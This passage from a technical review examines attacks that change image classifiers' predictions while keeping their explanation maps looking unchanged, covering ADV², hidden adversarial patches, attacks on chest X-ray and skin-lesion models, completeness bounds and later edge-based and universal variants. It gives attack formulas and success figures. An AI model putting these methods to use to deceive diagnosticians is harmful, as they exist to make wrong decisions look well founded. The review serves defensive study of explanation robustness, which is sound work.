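Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on a classifier that had come second in a 2018 competition for diagnosing skin lesions. The classifier sorts photographs into seven diseases with a weighted accuracy of 82.27%. The average IoU between the original and attacked maps exceeded 0.62 for all four interpreters. The L1 distance between the maps was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 after PGD.

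The attack therefore works on a competitive medical model as well as on the standard networks. The published figures for this test cover the maps but not the success rate for the predictions. No dermatologists took part.

### Random target maps and the alignment hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues proposed that a gap between the classifier and the interpreter lets an attacker change the prediction but keep the explanation map, two goals that seem opposed. They tested this idea by trying to steer the two outputs in unrelated directions.

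In one experiment, the target map was a randomly placed rectangle or circle, with values of 1 inside and 0 outside. ADV² reached the target class for 99% to 100% of the images. The table compares the resulting maps with the random target and with the original map, again by L1 distance on ResNet.

| Distance of the new map from | Gradient | CAM | MASK | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original map | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
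| the random target | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

In another experiment, they took the target map from an unaltered photograph of a different class. The attack then had to make the classifier assign an image to one class and the interpreter produce a map from another. The classifier assigned every image to its target class, and the interpreter's maps closely resembled the target maps.

The attack controls CAM and RTS strikingly well, but the gradient result is less convincing because the target maps are mostly zeros. A blank map's distance from such a target equals the fraction of the image that the shape covers, so a distance of 0.10 could mean that the attack matched little more than the empty background.

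Zhang and colleagues conclude that a classifier and its interpreter are often not fully aligned. They suggest that each interpreter captures one aspect of the classifier's behaviour. The gradient map captures local sensitivity, CAM captures the features in the last layers, and MASK captures the effect of hiding parts of the input. RTS uses features from a separate encoder and patterns from its own training data. An attacker therefore only has to keep the classifier behaving normally in the one respect the interpreter measures.

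The experiments show that an attacker can set the prediction and the map separately, but not that the resulting maps are wrong. Altering the image may have put the evidence for the new class inside the random circle, in which case a map that highlights the circle is correct. This is quite plausible for MASK, because hiding a circle that it highlights in the altered image should weaken the new prediction.

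The ADV² experiments don't test whether the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels. One could test this by altering those pixels and measuring the drop in the score, as Heo and colleagues did with their retrained networks. The case that the explanation is misaligned with the classifier is strongest for RTS, because a mask network that doesn't use the classifier cannot respond to a change in what the classifier relies on.

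### Transfer between interpreters

If each interpreter captures a different aspect of the classifier's behavior, an image tuned to one interpreter should produce suspicious maps on the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet by running images made for one interpreter through the other three. Each entry is the L1 distance between the resulting map and the original map.

| Map computed with | Image made for gradient | Image made for CAM | Image made for MASK | Image made for RTS | Image made for no interpreter (PGD) |
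|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An adversarial image's map always stays close to the original on the interpreter the attack targeted. On other interpreters, the map usually changes about as much as it does under PGD, so controlling one interpreter's map gives the attacker little advantage on the others.

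This pattern varied with the interpreter the images were made for. Images made for CAM disturbed all three other interpreters less than PGD did, with a distance of 0.13 instead of 0.22 on RTS. Images made for MASK disturbed the other interpreters more than PGD did. Their distance of 0.74 on RTS is more than three times the PGD figure. Since RTS maps are nearly binary, this would mean about three quarters of the pixels switched between highlighted and not highlighted. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on this number, and it may be an error.

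The attacks transferred poorly between interpreters, which fits the idea that interpreters measure different things and suggests that using several together could be a defence. But the attacker in this test optimised against one interpreter at a time, so the table doesn't show how hard it would be to fool all four at once.

### Patches that the map should highlight

ADV² can change any pixel, so nobody knows which region a correct map of the altered image should highlight. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, designed a test in which the correct region is known. They used an adversarial patch, a small square that an attacker can fill with any colours and paste onto an image to change the prediction. Only the pixels inside the square change, so the cause of the new prediction must be there, and a map that doesn't highlight the square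 has missed it.

The patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or 8.2% of the area. It usually sat in the top left corner, away from the main object. Let $B_i = 1$ inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let $z$ be the contents of the patch. The attacker solves

$$\min_z \; \ell(\tilde x, t) + \lambda \sum_i B_i \, \hat G_i(\tilde x, t), \qquad \tilde x = (1 - B) \odot x + B \odot z ,$$

where $\hat G(\tilde x, t)$ is the Grad-CAM map for the target class, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The first term lowers the loss for the target class $t$. The second is the share of the map that falls on the patch, which Subramanya and colleagues call the energy ratio. Unlike the map loss in ADV², it does not require the map to resemble any particular picture, as long as the highlights lie somewhere else.

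The attacker starts with a patch of random colours and takes 750 signed gradient steps, as in PGD. The brightness range is the only limit on the changes, with no small perturbation budget, so a person can see the patch in the image even though the attack hides it in the explanation map.

The main test used VGG19 with batch normalisation and all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The table compares ordinary patches with those trained to stay dark in the map.

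| Classifier | Ordinary patch: target class reached | Ordinary patch: energy ratio | Hidden patch: target class reached | Hidden patch: energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAINext | 94.34% | 37.90% | 94.70% | 3.2% |
| GAINext, one patch per class | 98.78% | 69.58% | 93.63% | 0.9% |

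A map with the same value everywhere would have an energy ratio of 8.2%. The hidden patches therefore received no more of the map's energy than their share of the image area, although they caused the error. Hiding the patch made the attack less effective on VGG19, where it missed the chosen class for about 22% of the images. Most of those images still got a wrong label, since only 2.95% of all images kept their original one. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the hidden patch was as effective as the ordinary one, and its energy ratio was 2.61%.

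GAINext's developers trained it on outlines of objects to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate, but this didn't protect it against the attack. For the last row of the table, the attacker trained a single patch for each of 20 classes and pasted it onto images that weren't used to train it. The patch for "cow" worked on only 34.3% of them, but most of the other patches worked on more than 90%.

Subramanya and colleagues also list the energy ratio of the ordinary patches for each class, and some are surprisingly low. The ordinary patch for "bus" changed 92.6% of the predictions with an energy ratio of 0.0%, and the one for "potted plant" changed 98.7% with a ratio of 1.1%. In both cases, Grad-CAM failed to highlight the patch that caused the error, even though the attacker had not tried to hide it.

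A dark square in the corner of the map could reveal the attack, so in a further test the attacker also raised the map's values in the top right corner to make the map look more even. The patch then had an energy ratio of 14.99%, compared with 76.96% for an ordinary patch, and the attack reached its target class on 83.5% of the images.

The hidden patches also stayed partly hidden in the maps of another interpreter, which slides a small black box across the image and records how much the score drops at each position. On GAINext, its energy ratio fell from 80.44% for ordinary patches to 31.59% for hidden ones. Subramanya and colleagues describe the patches as hidden in these maps too, but 31.59% is still almost four times the patch's share of the area, so an analyst might well notice the patch.

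These results are better evidence of a wrong map than the random targets in ADV². However, Grad-CAM is computed from the last convolutional layer, where each cell responds to a much larger area of the image than the spot it covers on the map. The patch can therefore activate cells far from its position, and those cells do raise the score for the wrong class. Grad-CAM may describe the layer correctly and still mislead anyone who reads the map as a guide to the pixels, as people usually do.

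Subramanya and colleagues also ran their attack without a patch, allowing changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel, and looked at the Grad-CAM map for the original class. They concede that this version doesn't prove the map wrong. They drew a box around the highlighted area and checked whether it matched the object. The error rate was 66.68% on the original images and 67.74% after an ordinary PGD attack, so PGD hardly changed how well the map located the object. An analyst who looked only at the map for the original class could have missed even an attack that didn't try to control the map.

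### Chest X-rays with reversed predictions

Another group, Zhang, Chao and colleagues, tested joint attacks on medical images. They first raised the problem at a medical imaging conference in *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022), then published a larger study, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023). They altered chest X-rays to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the attribution map similar, separately for seven interpreters and five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

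They measured the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the finding a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the attack, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93, depending on the finding. The table shows the AUC ranges across the five findings for ResNet-152 after the attack, along with the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and new maps.

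| Interpreter | AUC after the attack | SSIM of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01–0.05 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.02–0.08 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00–0.09 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.00–0.09 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00–0.02 | 0.81–0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00–0.02 | 0.79–0.87 |
| XRAI (scores whole regions) | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.85 |

An AUC near zero is much worse than guessing. It means the attack reversed the ranking, so almost every X-ray with the finding scored below those without it. The results for DenseNet-121 were similar, with an AUC of at most 0.12 and an SSIM between 0.74 and 0.88.

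The SSIM figures are hard to judge alone, because there is no matching figure for an ordinary attack. The same study's explanation-only attacks allow a rough comparison. They deliberately moved the maps towards a different target, which reduced the SSIM with the original map to between 0.23 and 0.72. All of the joint attacks scored above that range, though the lowest gradient scores were only just above it.

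For gradient maps, the researchers explain the result with a Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is the change to the image and $H$ is the Hessian, then approximately

$$S(x + \delta) - S(x) \approx \delta^\top \nabla S(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H \delta .$$

The score can change through the first term, $\delta^\top \nabla S$, which does not appear in the change to the map. Where the network is almost linear, $H\delta$ is small, and the attacker can change the predicted class while keeping the gradient nearly the same. The argument doesn't cover complete maps such as integrated gradients, whose total has to change with the score.

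The study also tested transfer between interpreters, and its result looks quite different from that of ADV². With ResNet-152, adversarial X-rays made for integrated gradients kept an SSIM of at least 0.70 on all six other interpreters. With DenseNet-121, only Grad-CAM fell clearly lower, to between 0.56 and 0.62. But most of these interpreters are closely related and process the same gradients, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose four of different types for ADV². A defender who combines several gradient-based maps may therefore gain less variety than they would expect from the number of maps.

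Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, measure how much the prediction and the saliency map change for each altered image, using a standard distance between distributions, and calculate the correlation between the two changes. The correlation would be 1 if the map always changed in proportion to the prediction. The highest value for any interpreter was 0.25. These values describe the maps under attack, not in everyday use, because the attacker chose image changes that would keep the map similar.

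The researchers also attacked a commercial vendor's prototype without knowing its internal design. Its AUC fell by 8.6% and its map was unaffected. The drop was much smaller than for the locally trained models, whose performance collapsed, but it shows that the weakness isn't limited to networks whose parameters the attacker knows.

### Similarity scores and human viewers

Zhang and colleagues use an IoU threshold of 0.5, which in object detection determines whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one. It gives little indication of whether an analyst would notice that a map has changed. If two highlighted regions have equal areas and an IoU of 0.5, they share two thirds of their pixels, so a third of the highlighted area can move, for example off a tumor on a scan, without failing the test. At the average IoU of 0.65 on MASK, about 21% would have moved.

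The published IoU scores are also averages, so they don't show how many individual maps fell below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues applied a threshold to turn the maps into highlighted regions, but they don't give its value. Their comparison with PGD is still informative because both attacks went through the same procedure. But it includes no baseline IoU for harmless changes, such as noise or compression, so we can't tell whether a joint attack disturbs a map more than those changes do.

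"Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire" describes the maps from ADV² as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, based on its authors' own inspection of examples. Neither the ADV² experiments nor the experiments with patches included independent viewers.

In the X-ray study, two radiologists examined 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50% if the task was to choose one image from each pair. The radiologists evidently could not see the alterations, although two readers are a small sample. However, the task concerned only the X-rays, and an attack of this kind also has to produce a convincing map. None of these experiments tested whether radiologists are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when a familiar-looking map appears next to it.

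## How far the map must move when the prediction changes, 2018 to 2020

The early joint attacks changed predictions while the maps stayed similar, but completeness limits how similar the maps can stay. If the scores in a map add up to the class score, a change in the class score must change at least one score in the map. Two results turn this into an inequality. Neither rules out ADV², because they don't compare the two maps that a viewer sees.

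### The proposition for integrated gradients

Zhang and colleagues prove the first result for a classifier with two classes, positive and negative. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of the positive class. The original image $x$ is negative, and the attacker wants an image $x^*$ that the classifier labels positive. The attacker's gain is the rise in probability, $P(x^*) - P(x)$.

To measure the effect on the explanation, they compute integrated gradients for $x^*$ but start the path at the original image instead of a black one:

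$$\Delta_i = (x^*_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P\big(x + \alpha (x^* - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

By completeness, these attributions add up to the difference in probability between the two ends of the path. A sum of numbers is never larger than the sum of their absolute values, so

$$P(x^*) - P(x) = \sum_i \Delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |\Delta_i| .$$

The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't quite support their conclusion that a confident misclassification requires a large difference between the original and the new map. The numbers $\Delta_i$ explain the step from one image to the other, whereas the two maps a viewer sees each start from the same fixed baseline. Two small functions show how much $\Delta_i$ can differ from the difference between the maps when that baseline is zero.

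| Score | Original → altered input | Total of $\lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | L1 distance between the maps | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1.01, 1.00) → (1.00, 1.01) | 0.01 | 2.02 | 0 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) → (2, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The maps in the first row are completely different but the total of $|\Delta_i|$ is almost zero, while the maps in the second row barely differ and the total is large.

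The inequality is easy to fix by requiring both maps to use the same baseline and explain the same class. By completeness, their sums then differ by exactly the change in score, so the L1 distance between them is at least that large, as both rows show.

Even the repaired version may constrain an attacker only slightly. A probability can rise by at most 1. If positive and negative attributions largely cancel, the absolute values in a map might total 50, and a change of 1 would alter the map by only 2%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can be loose and that an attacker could also rely less on gradients. They cite their skin-lesion results as an example of a loose constraint, but integrated gradients was not among the four interpreters in that test.

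### The two-class bound, line by line

Boopathy and colleagues compare the actual maps, allow any number of classes and cover every complete interpreter. They measure the change with the two-class discrepancy $D$, which is the average of the L1 changes in the maps for the original class $y$ and the attacker's class $y'$.

The proof starts with the attacker's class. Completeness holds for both images, and the score of the baseline cancels:

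$$S_{y'}(x^*) - S_{y'}(x) = \sum_i \big[ I_i(x^*, y') - I_i(x, y') \big] \le \lVert I(x^*, y') - I(x, y') \rVert_1 .$$

The same argument for the original class, with the two images in the opposite order, gives

$$S_y(x) - S_y(x^*) \le \lVert I(x, y) - I(x^*, y) \rVert_1 .$$

Adding the two lines produces $2D$ on the right. On the left, the four scores can be regrouped by image:

$$\big[ S_{y'}(x^*) - S_y(x^*) \big] + \big[ S_y(x) - S_{y'}(x) \big] \le 2D .$$

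The first bracket is the lead of the attacker's class on the altered image. If the attack succeeded, this lead can't be negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is

$$D(x, x^*) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \big[ S_y(x) - S_{y'}(x) \big],$$

half the classification margin on the original image. (Readers who check the printed proof will find $y$ instead of $y'$ in one of the norms, which is a misprint.)

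The perturbation budget doesn't appear in the result, so a larger budget gives the attacker more images to choose from but doesn't lower the bound. Keeping the first bracket gives a stricter bound, equal to half the sum of the margins before and after the attack. An attacker who wants the new class to win by a wide margin must therefore change the maps more than one who accepts a narrow margin.

The lower bound also depends on the choice of L1 distance. An attacker can spread a required change evenly over all $n$ entries of a map, which makes its Euclidean length $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its L1 length. The lower bound for a Euclidean version of $D$ is therefore only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the L1 bound, or 1/7 for a grid of 49 cells and 1/224 for a map of 50,176 pixels.

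The number of classes the measure covers has a similar effect. If it covers only the original class, the attacker can raise the rival's score and leave the original's unchanged, so completeness doesn't require the measured map to change. Averaging over all $C$ classes includes both the original and the rival, but it lowers the guaranteed minimum change from half the margin to $1/C$ of it.

### A test with growing budgets

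Boopathy and colleagues tested these measures by attacking them. Their attacker solves

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \lambda \max\Big\{ \max_{j \ne y'} S_j(x + \delta) - S_{y'}(x + \delta),\; -\tau \Big\} + D(x, x + \delta).$$

The first term stops falling once the target class leads by $\tau = 0.1$, so the attacker then gains nothing from making the classifier more confident and can concentrate on the maps. The researchers lowered $\lambda$ as far as the attack allowed, then repeated the experiment with $D$ measured over one class, two classes or all classes.

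For each image, they first found the smallest budget at which ordinary PGD succeeds. They then compared how much the map changed at that budget and at one 60% larger. The table gives their L1 results for CAM. Each score is the total difference between the maps, divided by the range of values in the original map. The percentages show how much the score changed with the larger budget. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so the score should fall.

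| Data | One class | Two classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.07 (4.9%) | 3.27 (1.3%) | 2.53 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.95 (8.7%) | 2.50 (3.0%) | 1.79 (4.6%) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 49.3 (6.0%) | 62.0 (2.0%) | 49.9 (3.3%) |

The scores are totals over all cells of a map, so they can't be compared between rows. Within each row, the two-class measure was the hardest to reduce and changed least with the larger budget. The same held for integrated gradients and for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM.

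The advantage was often small, however. On MNIST, the two-class score for CAM was only 6% above the one-class score, and for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 the difference was less than 1%. Checking one class isn't enough, and a single example shows this more clearly than these averages do. When the attack changed the prediction for a photograph of a monkey to "fish" while controlling only the "monkey" map, the "fish" map ended up less correlated with its original than after ordinary PGD.

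Boopathy and colleagues also used small networks to check how close the attacks came to the theoretical lower bound. The median discrepancy was 9.82 on MNIST and 4.36 on CIFAR-10, against 8.11 and 3.54 for a quantity labelled "classification margin" in the table. According to the text, this quantity is the right-hand side of the inequality, which would be half the margin. If so, the discrepancies were at most about 23% above the lower bound. If it is the full margin, they were about two and a half times the lower bound, and the bound is much less tight than Boopathy and colleagues suggest.

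### Why this does not refute ADV²

The two-class discrepancy compares each class's map on the original image with the same class's map on the altered image. Interpreters normally explain the predicted class, so a viewer instead compares the old class's map on the original image with the new class's map on the altered one.

Suppose a two-pixel image has the maps in the first row below, and an attacker finds an altered version in which the maps are swapped.

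| | Map for A | Map for B | Scores of A and B | Prediction | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 and 1 | A | (4, 1) |
| Altered | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 1 and 5 | B | (4, 1) |

The prediction has changed, but the displayed map is exactly the same. The maps for A and B have each moved by 3 + 1 = 4, so the two-class discrepancy is 4. The margin on the original image was also 4, so the bound required a discrepancy of at least 2. The attack therefore satisfies the bound without changing the map the viewer sees.

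Completeness does constrain the displayed maps, but the attacker can satisfy the constraint:

$$\lVert I(x^*, y') - I(x, y) \rVert_1 \ge \big| S_{y'}(x^*) - S_y(x) \big| .$$

The right-hand side is zero if the new class gets the same score on the altered image as the old class had on the original. An attacker who matches these scores faces no minimum change to the map.

Boopathy and colleagues describe the earlier attacks as limiting how much the map for a single class changes. Noppel and Wressnegger instead define an explanation-preserving attack by the explanations the system outputs before and after the attack, which are what a viewer sees. They also point out that when the predicted class changes, the new map explains something different, such as why the image shows a cat instead of why it shows a dog.

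The swapped maps prove that completeness permits such an attack, but not that a small perturbation can produce a suitable image for a real network. In the ADV² experiments with CAM, the displayed maps stayed close to the originals, which is evidence that it can. CAM is complete on its coarse grid, so the bound applied to those images too, and the unscaled maps for the individual classes must have moved by at least the required amount.

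### What else weakens the bound in practice

Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, for example by dividing it by its total or its highest value. This removes the information that the proof relies on. Suppose the map for A shrinks from (4, 1) to (2, 0.5), and the map for B stays at (3, 0). A's score falls from 5 to 2.5, so the prediction changes to B, whose score is still 3. But after dividing each map by its total, A's map is (0.8, 0.2) before and after the change, and B's is (1, 0). The discrepancy between the rescaled maps is zero, although the bound for the raw maps is 1. Rank correlation does not detect the change either, because it also ignores scale. In their experiments, Boopathy and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing both maps by the same number, taken from the original.

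Plotting absolute values causes a similar problem. If a map changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1), its sum falls from 2 to 0, but a picture of the absolute values looks the same. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) displays integrated gradients this way.

Many interpreters aren't complete. Of the four in the main ADV² tests, the bound covers only CAM, because the maps from the plain gradient, MASK and RTS don't add up to a class score. Grad-CAM generally loses completeness when it sets negative totals to zero.

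For inputs close to the decision boundary, the required change is small even if all the conditions hold. In the CIFAR-10 test, Boopathy and colleagues list margins of at most 0.52 for the lowest tenth of images and at least 8.43 for the highest tenth. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can also choose the runner-up, for which the margin is smallest. The raw margin is hard to judge by itself, because multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the margin and the maps by ten without changing any prediction.

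The most serious obstacle is that the discrepancy can't be calculated without the original input. In the swapped example, an analyst who has only the altered image can compute both maps, (1, 0) for A and (4, 1) for B, but an ordinary image of class B could have the same two maps. The bound is useful when someone has kept a trusted copy of the original. It is also useful during training, when the unaltered image is available, and some defences build on it there.

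Noppel and Wressnegger warn that stable maps help a joint attacker, but the bound also shows that this does not apply to all stable maps. If the two-class discrepancy stays below half the margin for every rival class and every input within the budget, no attack within that budget can change the prediction, so maps this stable protect the classifier. Noppel and Wressnegger's definitions of stability are weaker because they allow an analyst to rescale the second map before comparing it with the first, which discards the map's total. Their warning holds for maps that are stable only in that weaker sense.

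### Joint and explanation-only attacks compared

Boopathy and colleagues write an explanation-only attack in almost the same form as their joint attack:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \lambda \max\Big\{ \max_{j \ne y} S_j(x + \delta) - S_y(x + \delta),\; 0 \Big\} - D_1(x, x + \delta),$$

where $D_1$ is the change in the map for the original class. The first term now protects the original class $y$ instead of promoting $y'$, and the minus sign rewards a change in the map instead of penalising it.

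| | Joint attack | Explanation-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wrong class with a map close to the original, or to another target | A different map, either any or a chosen one |
| Constraint | A small change to the input | A small change to the input, with the same class or nearly the same outputs |
| Access in the first attacks | Classifier and interpreter, including gradients | Classifier and interpreter, including gradients |
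| Limit set by completeness | The displayed map's total must match the new class's score | The map's total must match a nearly unchanged score |
| Typical harm | A wrong decision that appears well founded | A correct decision with misleading reasons |

Which harm is worse depends on who uses the system and for what. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, reason through the cases without testing them on users. If nobody has time to check a decision, as in a self-driving car, the attacker only needs to cause a wrong prediction and can ignore the explanation. If the explanation matters more than the prediction, changing the explanation alone can be enough. For example, a bank's model may correctly reject a loan application but give the wrong reasons, so the applicant tries to fix the wrong problems.

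A joint attack does the most damage when the user can follow an explanation but can't make the diagnosis independently. Experts normally recognise a wrong class, so Vadillo and colleagues expect an attack on them to succeed only if the input or the explanation is ambiguous. For instance, a photograph might show two objects and the map might highlight the less important one. This makes it difficult for attackers to keep the original map, because a map that highlights a dog's head gives little support to the label "fish", even if it matches the original perfectly. The attacker needs a map that is plausible for both classes, which the similarity scores in the ADV² experiments don't measure.

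With the class score held constant, completeness fixes only the sum of the map. The attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues showed how freely an explanation-only attacker can rearrange the rest, so the practical limit is how strongly the map reacts to the input. Wang and Kong derive an upper bound on the change. If the map responds roughly linearly to small alterations, and the alteration has a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$, then

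$$\lVert I(x + \delta, y) - I(x, y) \rVert_2 \le \xi_{\max}\, \varepsilon ,$$

where $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the table of the map's derivatives. It measures how fast the map changes when the attacker alters the input in the most effective direction. For the usual budget per pixel, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, and the simplest substitute multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is a factor of about 388. Wang and Kong also derive a tighter version that uses completeness to take account of the unchanged label. In more than 10 million attacks, no map moved further than their bounds allowed.

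This bound grows with the budget, unlike the lower bound by Boopathy and colleagues. A defender can use this bound to work out how much an explanation could have changed, whereas the lower bound gives an attacker the minimum change in the maps for the two classes.

A joint attacker who wants to preserve the original map must match its whole pattern, not just its total, and also change the class. This seems harder than an explanation-only attack in which any new map will do, but an explanation-only attacker who wants a particular map has just as many pixels to match. Experiments on undefended networks don't show which attack is harder, because both kinds succeeded almost every time. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) still describes attackers as able to manipulate predictions and explanations arbitrarily with imperceptible changes to the input.

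Changing the interpreter can reverse which attack is harder. In the earlier linear example, with the score $S(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ and the input (0.4, 0.5), the map of absolute gradients is the same at every input, so a joint attack preserves it automatically and an explanation-only attack is impossible.

With gradient times input, the map is (0.8, −0.5). An explanation-only attacker can move the input to (0.45, 0.6), which keeps the score at 0.3 and changes the map to (0.9, −0.6). Class B's score is $-S(x)$, so its map is $(-2x_1, x_2)$. A joint attacker who wants this map to match the original would need the input (−0.4, −0.5). That requires changing the features by 0.8 and 1.0, while changing each by just over 0.1 is enough to flip the prediction.

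## Joint attacks with less access, on newer models and through backdoors, 2020 to 2026

ADV² needs the gradients of both the classifier and the interpreter, and it runs a new search for every image. Later attacks keep its combined loss but need less access, reuse one perturbation for many images, or target vision transformers. Other work changes the classifier's weights instead of optimising the image.

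### Confining the noise to edges

Noise is easy to see in a smooth area such as the sky and hard to see along the outline of an object. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, use this in an attack called AdvEdge. They keep the loss of ADV² and change only the update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon \Big( x^{(k)} - \alpha \, W \odot \mathrm{sgn}\big( \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(k)}) \big) \Big).$$

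Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss plus the weighted map loss, and $W_i$ is the strength of the edge at pixel $i$. A Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, calculates this strength from the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. A second version, AdvEdge+, turns the weights into a mask, so that only pixels with an edge strength above 0.1 can change.

AdvEdge mostly slows down the noise in smoother areas, while AdvEdge+ keeps it out. Each full step changes a pixel by one brightness level out of 255, the total change is limited to about eight levels, and the attack runs for 300 steps. If edge strengths range from 0 to 1, AdvEdge changes a pixel with a strength of 0.1 by a tenth of a level per step, so the pixel can still reach the limit in about 80 steps.

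Abdukhamidov and colleagues also say the noise is limited to edges that overlap with the attribution map. The printed update doesn't enforce this, because $W$ depends only on the image and the map affects the update only through the loss. In their later black-box papers, they define the mask as the intersection of the edges and the map.

They tested the attacks on 1,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set modelled on ImageNet, using the same two networks and four interpreters as the ADV² experiments. They also reran ADV² for comparison. With PGD, all three attacks reached the target class 100% of the time. With two other ways of generating the perturbation, the success rates were 94% to 100%.

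With PGD, AdvEdge and AdvEdge+ left the images closer to the originals than ADV² did, as measured by structural similarity. When they shifted pixels sideways instead, they needed more noise than ADV². The effect on the maps was mostly small. The table gives the L1 distance between the original and attacked maps on ResNet-50 with PGD, next to the figures Zhang and colleagues originally published for ADV².

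| Interpreter | ADV², original figures | ADV², new run | AdvEdge | AdvEdge+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| CAM | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| MASK | 0.09 | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.482 |
| RTS | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.097 |

The gap between the first two columns is far larger than any improvement from using edges. For MASK, the new run of ADV² gave a distance six times the published one, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues used the original code. They ran fewer steps on different images, and they may have scaled the maps differently.

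ADV² seems to have had little control over the MASK and RTS maps in the new run, so a difference in scale can't be the whole explanation. ADV² images made for CAM changed the MASK maps slightly less (0.523) than images made for MASK (0.545), and images made for the gradient map changed the RTS maps less (0.092) than images made for RTS (0.098). The new run confirms that ADV² changes predictions reliably and preserves CAM maps, but not that it preserves MASK and RTS maps as well as Zhang and colleagues reported.

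All three attacks had trouble with two kinds of images. They often couldn't find a change that satisfied both goals when the original map was scattered across the whole image. For images close to the decision boundary, even a small change could move the map's focus to a different object.

### One perturbation for a whole class

An attacker who has to run hundreds of steps for each image can't easily attack a live camera. SingleADV, introduced by Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) in *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, computes in advance one perturbation that makes a classifier mistake a whole class for another, such as dogs for geese. It is designed to keep the explanation map of each dog the same and to let the classifier still recognise other classes.

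The search keeps a running perturbation $p$ and subtracts it from every training image. Half of each batch comes from the source class (dogs) and half from other classes. For the dogs, the attack calculates the average gradient $\bar g_s$ of a loss that favours "goose" and penalises changes in the map. For the other images, it calculates an average gradient $\bar g_o$ meant to keep their predictions correct. It then combines them:

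$$\xi = \tfrac{1}{2} \big( \bar g_s + r \, \bar g_o \big),$$

where $r$ is the average size of the dogs' gradients divided by the average size of the others'. Without this factor, the dogs would probably dominate, because an image that the classifier already recognises with confidence has a very small gradient. The attack smooths $\xi$ over successive batches, adds the result to $p$, and cuts back any entry that exceeds the budget.

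The tests covered four ImageNet networks, the interpreters CAM, gradient and MASK, and three pairs of classes. On images that the search had not used, the perturbation produced the chosen wrong class 74% of the time on average, with an average confidence of 0.78. Inception-V3 was the hardest network to fool, with success rates of 63% to 68% depending on the interpreter. ADV² reaches its target class almost every time, so an attacker who reuses one perturbation succeeds about a quarter less often.

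The maps from CAM and the gradient kept an IoU above 0.6 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so this result doesn't depend on a well-chosen threshold. MASK scored much lower. Abdukhamidov and colleagues attribute this to MASK running a separate optimisation for each image, which even a little noise can disturb.

The perturbation also changed the predictions for about 33% of images from other classes, compared with 41.5% for an earlier attack of this type that ignored the map. Abdukhamidov and colleagues call this a limited impact, but the importance of these errors depends on how the attacker applies the perturbation. An attacker who adds it only to pictures of dogs avoids them. If the perturbation affects every input, for example through a film on the camera lens, the system would suddenly mislabel about a third of images from other classes, and this would soon attract attention.

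### Training a substitute on the target's answers

In the black-box version of SingleADV, the attacker trains a substitute model on the target model's outputs for unlabelled images, then uses the substitute's gradients to compute the perturbation.

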